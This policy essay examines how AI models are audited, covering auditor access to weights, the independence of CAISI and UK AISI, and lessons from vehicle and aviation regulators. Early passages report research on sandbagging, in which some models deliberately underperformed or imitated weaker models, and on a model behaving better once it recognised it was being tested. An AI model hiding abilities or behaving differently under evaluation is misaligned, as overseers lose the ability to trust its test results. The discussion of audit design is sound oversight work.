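Most testing of closed models relies on black-box access, in which the evaluator sends the model a request and reads the reply without seeing the weights or the calculations in between. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that this access is too limited for a rigorous audit.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues start from the point that rare failures are hard to find. An evaluator who can only query the model has to guess which wording might produce a harmful answer. An evaluator with the weights can use a computer to calculate which small changes to the wording make that answer more likely, and apply them step by step. The evaluator can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seemed absent appears after a few examples. They also wanted auditors to see how the developer had trained and tested the model, because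 the cause of a fault is seldom clear from its outputs.

A 2025 experiment involving UK AISI supports part of this case. Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a second team try to identify which ones. Querying the models failed when one convincingly imitated a weaker model. Further training was much more effective at drawing out the hidden ability, and a single correct example could be enough. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had underperformed deliberately. Even with full access, the second team could not reliably identify the models that had.

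Access to a model's internals may also help testers deal with evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test and suppressed them, which can't be done through an ordinary API. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

A model's internals are much harder to interpret than a car's software. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen's defeat device by analysing the code in the engine's control unit, where engineers had written the conditions for detecting a test. A model's weights are billions of numbers set by training, and no single number specifies what the model will do when it recognises an evaluator. An agency that demanded the weights would gain very little unless it also hired people who could work with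 them.

Developers refuse deeper access mainly because of competition and the safety implications of their models. OpenAI gave both reasons in its 2023 report on GPT-4 for withholding the model's size, design and training data.

The safety argument for limiting testers' access is strongest for the weights. Anyone who copies the weights file can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. Every additional organisation that stores the file is another target for thieves. State evaluators also make mistakes, as AISI's July incident showed, although nobody stole a model then.

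An evaluator can work with the weights without taking a copy. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggested letting auditors run their own methods through a controlled interface, or work at secure sites. Vehicle inspectors do something similar when they read confidential analyses on the maker's premises. The developer would have to provide staff time and computing, and the evaluator would have to trust equipment that the developer controls.

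Trade secrets are a better reason for keeping information from the public than for keeping it from the evaluator. NHTSA, for example, reads the crash accounts that it withholds from the public. Under the EU regulation, outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must protect confidential information, and the Commission must consider their security before appointing them. Developers may still worry that an expert will later work for a competitor and use a training method learned during the evaluation.

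The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed the broad access powers when the Commission published its draft. The power to switch off logging may be harder to use than the others. It keeps the evaluator's questions private, but developers also rely on their logs to detect model theft. Evaluators could reduce this conflict by working on a sealed computer with no outside connection. The developer would record who enters the room and what equipment they bring, but not what they ask.

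## Independence from industry and from the government of the day

An evaluator with full access to a model may still come under pressure to report less than it found. The developer has a product to sell, and the government may want to please the developer or avoid an argument about its own policy. A tester is independent of industry if companies cannot stop or soften its findings, and independent of the government of the day if ministers or presidents cannot. A tester can easily have one kind of independence without the other. For example, a university test track may rely on carmakers' fees but be little affected by a change of government. A ministry's own testers may not depend on companies at all, but they may still lose their director suddenly.

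Outsiders seldom learn that somebody has softened a report, because they see only the final version. They can still look at the arrangements that would make it easy:

- who appoints and dismisses the head
- who chooses what to test
- who can hold back a report
- where staff worked before and where they go next
- whether the body must also promote the industry

Most of these signs can reveal pressure from government or industry, though none proves that anyone has interfered. For example, a director has reason to please a minister who can dismiss them at will, and to avoid offending a developer they hope to work for next.

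### What Mcity's members pay for

In July 2015 the University of Michigan opened Mcity, a mock town in Ann Arbor where companies and researchers test self-driving and connected vehicles. Michigan's transport department was a partner. Fifteen companies, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, each committed $1 million over three years to join the top tier of members, and 33 others committed $150,000 each, for a total of about $20 million. In return they got access to the track, a say in planning the research and early contact with students they might want to hire.

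The members therefore had some influence over what Mcity studied, but their interests differed. The top tier also included the insurer State Farm, which pays claims for crashes and so has more reason than a carmaker to want data that reflects badly on vehicles. The university appoints Mcity's director, and its professors publish their own research, whereas a company that tests a prototype on the track normally keeps the results private.

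Member funding was also fairly harmless because Mcity did not decide which cars could go on the road, so carmakers could not use their funding to sway that decision. Mcity's researchers have developed a safety test for self-driving vehicles, which checks basic driving skills and then how the vehicle copes with unpredictable traffic. Members can decline to take the test, but if a state required it for a permit, carmakers would be funding the body that examined them. The state would then have to pay for the examiners itself or at least keep members from influencing the choice of scenarios.

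### Promoting drones and judging their safety

Until 1996, American law required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May of that year a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the FAA's lenient supervision of the airline partly on this double duty. Congress then made safety the agency's highest priority, but the law still requires the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

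The agency's drone programmes combine the two aims. BEYOND, for example, collects evidence for safety rules and also tries to measure the economic and social benefits of drones. Some of the organisations running the programmes have a stronger interest in growth than the FAA does. The Indiana Economic Development Corporation, which has one of the newest test sites, exists to attract employers to the state, so it has an interest in its clients' trials succeeding.

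The FAA, not the test site, decides whether a company may fly, which limits the damage. The FAA can be stricter than the client would like, as it was with the insurer that worked with the Virginia site.

The FAA's own independence is harder to secure because it relies on manufacturers for much of its evidence. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, the agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, some of whom felt pressure from their managers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which employees do such work and prohibited managers from interfering with them. Congress had removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mandate more than 20 years before the crashes, which suggests that a safety agency can depend too much on an industry even when it no longer has a legal duty to promote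 it.

### Staff, partners and the right to see a report first

CAISI also has a promotional role. NIST describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government and tasks it with helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The Commerce Department, which houses it, exists largely to promote economic growth. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State for this reason.

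Both state evaluators recruit from the companies they test, because few people have learned to evaluate frontier models anywhere else. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment research at OpenAI. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These recruits know where a developer might have cut corners, but they may also have friends there, share its assumptions or own its stock.

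Governments have ordinary remedies for financial conflicts of interest. When Britain chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair its AI taskforce in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build AI models. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. An evaluator can also keep a company's former employees off the team that tests its models, though this soon becomes awkward when the evaluator has a small staff and there are only a handful of developers.

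Staff also move from government to AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, oversaw its original testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office (Insurance Journal, 2025), and later joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests that she gave the company easier terms. A rule that made senior officials wait a year or two before joining a developer would spare them suspicion of favoring a future employer, but it would also make it harder for the government to recruit, and it already pays far less than the companies.

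Companies sometimes support the evaluators' other work. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, for example, are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI launched in 2025. The fund pays outside researchers rather than AISI's testers, so it gives the companies no direct influence over an evaluation.

Neither government has published its testing agreements in full, so it is harder to establish whether a developer can change a report before the public sees it. A right to check a draft for mistakes and trade secrets is common and mostly harmless, but a right to refuse publication would let the developer choose which findings the public sees. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a company allowed to remove anything "confidential" could apply the word to an embarrassing result.

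Many findings reach the public only through the developer's system card, and the developer decides how much to include. Transformer points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI is better at the work, but CAISI may have found flaws that it reported only in private or that the government classified.

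No Chinese developer has this sort of influence over CAISI, because CAISI can download open models without an agreement. That may be one reason why its most detailed recent public reports are about Chinese models, with American models included mainly for comparison. The reports show how far DeepSeek is behind, but not whether CAISI would be equally blunt about a new model from OpenAI.

### CAISSI's leadership and reports in 2026

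In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the department picked Chris Fall instead. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. The accounts disagree about how far he had got, but in both he was dropped before he could have done anything wrong in the post. His past employment might have raised doubts about his independence from industry, but instead it appears to have lost him the government's confidence.

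White House officials were already becoming involved in running the centre. In about the same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage it jointly, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed in October.

Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

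The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House had restricted CAISI, and that month the administration stopped it from publishing assessments of models. A week before the report, Trump had signed an order on a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, but not CAISI, in charge of this work, and let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

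Objections came from both parties. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports help other researchers and alert businesses to security flaws in Chinese models. The day before, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

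The halt did not last long for Chinese models. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) published a summary of its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The report gave details that a reader could use to dispute it, including the number of attempts and the lack of active defenders.

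Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) noted that Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study these issues and publish evaluations where appropriate. CAISI's summary of GLM-5.2 fits his complaint, since its main findings cover abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship.

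Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department gave no reason. A department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna's letter treats the departure as a second dismissal by the White House, but that day's news reports describe a resignation. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, the date of the AP report carried by ABC News.

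In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report relayed by Reuters. In November, the AP described a looser arrangement, in which the White House had only asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has continued to issue guidance under its newest name, including advice that NIST lists in its recent news on preparing for incidents while models are being trained and tested. Such guidance helps testers, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed.

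### Influence in the White House, silence outside it

Critics told the AP they feared that the new arrangement would let political officials alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to Trump.

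The hopeful view has some evidence behind it, because CAISI had little influence where it was, and even an independent tester's findings are of little use if they never reach the people making decisions. Transformer describes the government's decision to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested one of them only days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall briefed officials on its abilities. But the decision came out of a contest between people with better access to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. A White House official gave a similar reason for moving the centre's leaders, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

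There is stronger evidence that officials have withheld the centre's findings than that they have altered them. Nobody has publicly shown that an official rewrote a result. But if the reported dates are right, the White House began to share control of the centre in April, and the centre's reports stopped in June. Cairncross's office also recently declined to release documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

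Both predictions could come true. The White House might start listening to CAISSI while Congress, outside researchers and companies that buy AI models learn less from it. The president would then have good technical advice, but those groups could not tell whether he had followed it.

An informal reporting line makes political influence harder to trace later. If a written rule gave the White House ten days to comment on a draft, a researcher or a congressional committee could ask what it had changed. A phone call suggesting that the centre wait until after an election leaves no comparable record. Officials could have most of the benefits of closer coordination and still commit the centre to publishing its unclassified findings within a fixed time of a model's release.

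### AISI inside a British ministry

AISI has little more legal protection than CAISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers created it without an act of Parliament and can change its purpose without one. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025, he said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also added a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to the loss of work on bias.

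On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and it later made similar arrangements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The department that wants these companies to invest in Britain also employs the people who look for dangerous flaws in their models. If AISI were about to publish something damaging during negotiations over a new data centre, no law would stop a minister from asking it to wait.

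UK AISI's published work is better evidence of its independence than its legal position is. Since its name change, AISI has continued to study loss of control and has reported harmful behaviour in named models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also published an account of its own failure in July 2026, when models it was testing attacked real people. In the same month, it published results for open Chinese models and announced that it would test Kimi K3 when the weights came out.

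AISI's leaders are close to the government too. Transformer notes that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. So a state evaluator can have direct access to a head of government and still publish. But AISI has published under ministers who wanted it to, and a less friendly minister would have the same powers Kyle used.

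### What the law gives accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, including every civil aviation accident in the country. Congress attached it to the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it completely in 1975. The board often has to judge the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which belongs to that department, and Congress concluded that the board could not do so properly from inside the department. In March 2025, for example, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly criticised the FAA for failing to act on years of data about near misses at Washington's Reagan airport, where a helicopter and an airliner had collided in January, killing 67 people.

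The board's legal position differs from that of the AI evaluators in almost every respect:

| | CAISSI | AISI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the head | The administration decides | The government decides | The president nominates five members, including the chair, and the Senate confirms them |
| Dismissal | At the administration's discretion | Civil service rules apply, but no special protection | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
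| Choice of cases | The administration sets priorities | Ministers set the remit | The law requires some investigations, and the board chooses others |
| Publication | Officials can stop it | No law requires it | The law requires public reports |
| Promoting the industry | Part of its mandate | Its ministry's job | No such duty |

Board members serve five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. By law, when the board sends a budget request or draft testimony to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no other agency may require the board to get its approval first. Under a similar rule, CAISSI's director could tell Congress that the centre needed more staff, or that officials were holding back its reports, without clearing the message with the Commerce Department.

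The NTSB still works closely with industry. When an airliner crashes, the manufacturer usually becomes a "party" to the investigation and sends engineers who know the aircraft. It is not allowed to send lawyers or insurers. The engineers help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to the information that investigators were producing, after finding that the company had disclosed confidential details of an investigation into a door panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. An AI evaluator could similarly draw on the knowledge of a developer's engineers without giving the company control of the report.

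This protection is now in dispute. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, before his term ended and without giving a public reason, and Brown sued. Also in May, the Supreme Court let Trump's dismissals of members of two other protected boards take effect while their lawsuits continued. The limit on dismissal protects members only if the courts enforce it. But the NTSB's duty to publish does not depend on that limit, and the Senate must still approve any new member.

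The House bill on CAISSI would give the centre some stability, since a future administration could not abolish it without Congress. But the centre would stay within the Commerce Department for now, and the bill only calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A body established by law is independent only if the law also specifies who can dismiss its head and when it must publish.

A duty to publish would also be harder to enforce for AI evaluations than for crash investigations. Airliner crashes are public, so people would notice if the NTSB never reported on one, but some of CAISI's evaluations cover unreleased models that it does not name. Unless the law also required a public list of completed evaluations, with a delay for unreleased models, nobody outside the government and the companies could tell which reports were missing.

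## How vehicle tests did and did not become binding

In 2017 the United States and Singapore both gave official backing to test sites for self-driving vehicles. Testing at the American sites had no legal consequences, but in Singapore a vehicle that fails its test at CETRAN may not drive itself on a public road. Other vehicle tests fall between these two in legal force. One of these, a test of automatic braking, began as a rating and became a legal standard.

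### The ten American proving grounds

The US Department of Transportation invited applications for its pilot programme of automated vehicle proving grounds on 22 November 2016, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016) was open to test tracks, race tracks, city centres, highways and campuses. Applicants had until 19 December to submit no more than 15 pages. Each had to appoint a safety officer, who would meet the other sites' officers every three months, and commit to sharing its approach to safety and its test data, except for anything proprietary or confidential.

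On 19 January 2017, a month after the deadline and on the Obama administration's last full day in office, U.S. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx named ten sites from 64 applicants. They included the Army's Aberdeen Test Center, the North Carolina Turnpike Authority and partnerships in Pittsburgh, Texas and central Florida. Foxx did not explain why these ten were chosen.

No act of Congress authorised the programme, so the next secretary, Elaine Chao, could end it on her own authority. She did so in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, released on 4 October 2018 (Eno Center for Transportation, *DOT Releases Version 3.0 of Autonomous Vehicle Guidance*, 2018). The policy's stated reason is that the department had no need to favour particular places or "pick winners and losers". It also reaffirms self-certification over type approval. Because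 American carmakers need no approval before selling a car, there would have been no approval decision for the proving grounds to inform, even if they had been busy.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds* gave Congress a fuller account. None of the ten sites had signed the data-sharing agreement, or any other agreement with the department, and none had shared test data or best practices with it. The planned "Community of Practice" had never formed. The department added that companies were already investing tens of billions of dollars in self-driving technology and testing it in many other places. It could not justify Foxx's choice of some sites over others.

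Officials wrote this after they had decided to drop the designations, so they had a reason to make the network look worthless. But any site that had signed an agreement could easily have contradicted them. They also admitted that the department had done nothing to support the sites, and it had lost interest for most of the programme's life. This suggests that the sites weren't solely to blame for the lack of data-sharing agreements.

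Accounts differ on how much federal money was intended for the ten sites. Bridge Michigan, a non-profit news site, reported that they were to share $20 million, which the Trump administration then rescinded. Eno Center for Transportation's *USDOT Announces Recipients of $60M in ADS Grants* puts the sum at $60 million. The call for applications promised no funding, and the department told Congress that it had directed no federal support to the sites. People at the sites may reasonably have hoped that federal designation would lead to funding, but it did not entitle them to any.

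In September 2019 the department awarded $60 million to eight projects, chosen from 73 applications in an open competition. Eno counts overlaps with the earlier list of designated proving grounds in Texas, Detroit and Contra Costa, California. The University of Iowa, whose driving simulator had been part of another designated site, also won about $7 million. The grants were for defined projects, such as driving on rural roads without detailed maps, so the department could specify what it wanted to learn, which it could not do with the proving grounds.

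### What became of three sites

The national designation mattered little. The driving simulator in Coralville, Iowa, lost it less than two years after receiving it, according to Innovation Iowa's *Coralville driving simulator loses national designation* (2018). The university still won its grant the following year.

The American Center for Mobility in Michigan also stayed open after losing the title, but it has had trouble paying its debts. Bridge Michigan found that the state had invested at least $67 million in it. Planners had predicted 7,800 jobs in the region, including about 2,000 at the site. By 2025 the state had forgiven a $15 million loan and suspended payments on another of $35 million. Auditors warned that the centre might have to consider bankruptcy if the state did not forgive the second loan too.

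The track earned $12 million in its first three years and $13.7 million from 2022 to 2024. Grants fell from $20 million in the period to 2021 to $3.4 million over the next three years. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told Bridge Michigan that developers now relied more on simulation and that, as the technology matured, they had to "get off the track onto the real world".

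The centre began to focus more on cybersecurity and sustainability in 2022, according to Concentrate's *American Center for Mobility marks 10 years of evolution and innovation*. It seems busier now. Ann Arbor SPARK's *At 10 Years Old, American Center for Mobility Is a Proving Ground* (2026) reports 5,596 hours of testing in 2025 and tenants in 90% of the centre's rental space. These figures do not show whether the centre can repay the state, and they come from a local development agency whose chief executive is also an officer of the centre. SPARK describes most of the testing as work that, "by design, you will never hear about". The centre sells confidentiality as part of its service, although the designated sites had promised to share their safety data openly.

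GoMentum Station, on a former naval weapons base in Contra Costa County, has changed owners, and its use has changed too. *AAA acquires largest autonomous vehicle test site in the USA* (Craig, 2019) reported that a regional branch of the American Automobile Association had bought it. *Secretary of Transportation Pete Buttigieg Visits Groundbreaking Vehicle Testing Facility* (Contra Costa Transportation Authority, 2022) reported that the branch was still managing it in September 2022. By June 2026, the Contra Costa Transportation Authority (2026) described itself as the owner and operator.

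*Innovations in Transportation* (Driller, 2026), a memo to California's transport commission, describes the authority's move from closed tests to pilot services for older and disabled passengers. Staff who will supervise the self-driving shuttles now train at GoMentum, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve them under the shuttle company's testing permit. The GoMentum track is therefore part of a binding process, but the process is binding because of the state's permit law, not the track's federal title.

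### Singapore's road permits

Singapore made rules for self-driving vehicle trials before it opened its test track. The *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2017), in force from 24 August 2017, prohibit anyone from testing a self-driving vehicle on a road without authorisation from the Land Transport Authority (LTA). The fine is modest, at up to S$2,000 for a first offence and S$5,000 for a repeat, and losing the authorisation would hurt a company more.

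The LTA can refuse an application, confine the vehicle to a small area, ban passengers or require a safety driver. It can order an authorised vehicle to undergo more tests, carried out by its own staff or by anyone it names. It can also suspend or cancel the authorisation. A company may appeal to the transport minister, but the suspension takes effect in the meantime.

Under the rules, the LTA also gets evidence from the road. Each vehicle must carry a recorder that logs its position twice a second, along with its speed, its sensor data and every human override of the system. It must also film the inside of the vehicle and the road. The company has to keep the data for three years, and the LTA can demand it in real time.

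The required tests have grown since the first trials. In 2018 a vehicle had to show that it could handle basic manoeuvres and stop for an obstacle, in an assessment that the LTA ran jointly with the Traffic Police, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* (2018). The Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles* now sets out two routes. The shorter one is for vehicles that have already done similar work elsewhere, with several vehicles and for at least a year. It has five stages:

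1. The Milestone 1 test, on CETRAN's closed track, covers basic manoeuvres.
2. The company demonstrates the vehicle on the route where it will operate.
3. Assessors review documents on how the company will manage the service.
4. They examine the company's ability to supervise and assist the vehicle remotely.
5. In the Deployment Readiness Assessment, the vehicle drives its approved route for a set period with an operator on board, who intervenes if necessary.

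A vehicle that completes all five can run without anyone on board to take over. Less mature vehicles also start with Milestone 1, but keep an operator on board throughout. To drive in heavy traffic or through complicated junctions, they must also pass Milestone 2, which adds simulation, harder track manoeuvres and a road test. To remove the operator, the company has to pass Milestone 2, build up a good record over a fixed period and then join the shorter route.

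The first test catches some ordinary problems. Niels de Boer, CETRAN's programme director, told reporters in September 2025 that foreign-built vehicles quite often failed to recognise the small turning arrows on Singapore's traffic lights, according to AfMA, an Australian fleet managers' association. Years of safe driving in a vehicle's home city would not have revealed this.

CETRAN carries out the tests, but the LTA makes the decision. De Boer explains in *AVT Expo Interview* (Verpraet, 2019) that each milestone brings a new licence with a larger area and fewer restrictions. A vehicle that fails Milestone 1 therefore stays off the road, and one that fails a later stage does not get the wider permission. The company has to show that its vehicle is ready, so the LTA can refuse permission without proving that the vehicle is dangerous.

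Conference slides by de Boer list support for developers among CETRAN's tasks, alongside testing for the LTA. A body that helps the developers it tests may want them to pass. Leaving the licence with the LTA reduces this risk, as does basing the readiness assessment on data from the road.

As part of that assessment, vehicles must cover enough distance on their actual route without a safety operator having to intervene, Acting Transport Minister Jeffrey Siow told Parliament, according to the Ministry of Transport. They must also handle various traffic scenarios and satisfy measures of public acceptance. Siow gave no figure for the distance. Interventions are far more common than deaths, so a regulator can learn how often they are needed from a modest amount of driving. If a shuttle covers 10,000 kilometres with no interventions, the formula that robot testers use gives 95% confidence that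 it needs fewer than about one intervention per 3,300 kilometres.

A cautious operator who brakes early makes a good vehicle look worse on this measure, and a company eager to pass could encourage its operators to delay braking. The LTA can look for signs of this in the recordings.

By September 2025 Singapore had carried out 104 evaluations, authorised 50 organisations and put 19 vehicles into service, according to AfMA. That December the transport company ComfortDelGro's first vehicles passed Milestone 1, which cleared them for trials on public roads (Fortune, 2025). The company planned to start with five shuttles.

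Passing the tests did not prevent every dangerous incident. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) reported in November that a self-driving vehicle had nearly hit a schoolgirl crossing a road. The LTA's first report on deployment and safety, published on 4 December, flagged seven incidents, none of which caused an injury or death, according to CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report on safety* (2026). The vehicles' permits let the LTA respond to such incidents, for example by shrinking their operating area or putting an operator back on board.

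### Automatic emergency braking

NHTSA has published advisory crash-test results for new cars since the late 1970s, and a 2005 law made carmakers print the ratings on the window sticker. One technology that NHTSA first promoted through this programme has since become compulsory.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to detect a likely collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. IIHS, the insurers' research body, began rating these systems in 2013. In November 2015 NHTSA announced that it would add AEB to its list of recommended technologies from the 2018 model year. A car that passed NHTSA's braking tests would get a mark on the agency's website, but its star rating would not change.

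In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. The required performance was low. IIHS ran one test at 12 mph and another at 25 mph, and a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in either test or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph would qualify but still hit the obstacle with 36% of its original kinetic energy.

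NHTSA expected the automakers' promise to bring automatic emergency braking (AEB) to all new cars three years sooner than a regulation could. Consumer groups, including the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen, had petitioned for a binding standard because nobody could enforce a promise. NHTSA rejected their petition in January 2017.

By the end of 2023, all 20 carmakers had met their pledge to fit AEB to at least 95% of the light vehicles they built, though some were slightly late. The pledge did not require the systems to improve or to detect pedestrians. In 2022 IIHS found that systems designed to detect pedestrians made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night, when many pedestrians die.

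Congress ordered NHTSA to write a standard for automatic braking in the infrastructure law of November 2021. NHTSA proposed one in 2023 and issued the final rule on 29 April 2024, as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127. It requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. They must detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

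A car at 62 mph has about six times as much energy as the same car at 25 mph, and the standard requires it to avoid the collision, not just soften it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' group, called this practically impossible with available technology and sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. NHTSA had already answered this objection in the rule, citing its test of a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid that met all the requirements for avoiding other vehicles. The carmakers could reply that one car on a test track does not prove that every model can do this reliably, or without braking for things that are not there, but either side could repeat the test.

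The rule gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, almost 14 years after NHTSA decided to include AEB in its ratings programme. No carmaker has to meet the standard yet. For most of the time since that decision, carmakers fitted the brakes because of the ratings and the pledge. NHTSA's years of testing also gave it procedures to build on when Congress demanded a rule.

### Laws for approving automated vehicles

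A self-driving system has to handle everything a driver does, not just the one function covered by a standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB). Governments have chosen different ways to decide whether such a system is good enough.

The UN vehicle forum started with automated lane keeping. In June 2020 it adopted a type-approval regulation that at first covered only motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system under the regulation in December 2021.

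The European Union went further in August 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which set out type approval for fully automated vehicles. It covered vehicles serving a fixed area or route and cars that park themselves. At first it applied only to small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of each type a year. The approval authority reviews the maker's file, has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road, and can refuse approval. An approved vehicle still needs permission to operate, because member states keep control over traffic and local transport services.

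The regulation also suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. Showing this at 95% confidence by driving alone would take

−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would need about 34 years. No authority can wait that long, so in practice it judges the maker's argument that the vehicle will meet the target.

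In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft of a much broader global regulation on automated driving, for the full forum to vote on in June. The draft adds a safety case to the audits, tests and monitoring in the forum's 2021 method. Under the draft, a system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. One version is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. The other is for countries such as the United States, which would have to put it through their own rule-making before it bound anyone. Because countries get at least six months' notice of a new UN regulation, even the first version could not take effect before about January 2027.

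Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It lets ministers authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The government can fine that company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation, and it is a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. The Act sets the safety standard as that of "careful and competent human drivers" and leaves the details to principles that ministers must publish. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027, but ministers decided in 2025 to allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

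The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving. A company may put its software in a car that meets the ordinary safety standards without showing NHTSA that the software can drive. But if a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals conflicts with standards written for human drivers, its maker needs an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies that had their safety cases independently assessed and agreed to report data regularly could have received exemptions to operate vehicles that did not meet every standard. NHTSA would have attached conditions suited to each vehicle.

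In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a framework that relaxed some crash reporting and let American-built vehicles use an exemption programme previously limited to imported test vehicles. That August, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox received the first exemption under the expanded programme, to demonstrate its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA also planned to rewrite standards that assume a human driver. These steps make it easier to put unusual vehicles on the road, but they do not create a federal driving test. In early 2026 House members proposed a law that would require developers to prepare a safety case.

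### Power, measurement and control of the test

Three conditions separate the tests that bound companies from those that did not. Where tests were binding, an authority already had the power to refuse permission or forbid a sale. It could define a pass in terms it could measure. It also chose the test method and could repeat the test or have someone else do so.

| Test | Power | Criterion | Control of the test | Effect of a failure |
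|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proving grounds | None | None | Each site's customers | None in law |
| Singapore's assessment | LTA can refuse road trials | Set manoeuvres, distance without intervention | LTA, through CETRAN | No permission, or no wider permission |
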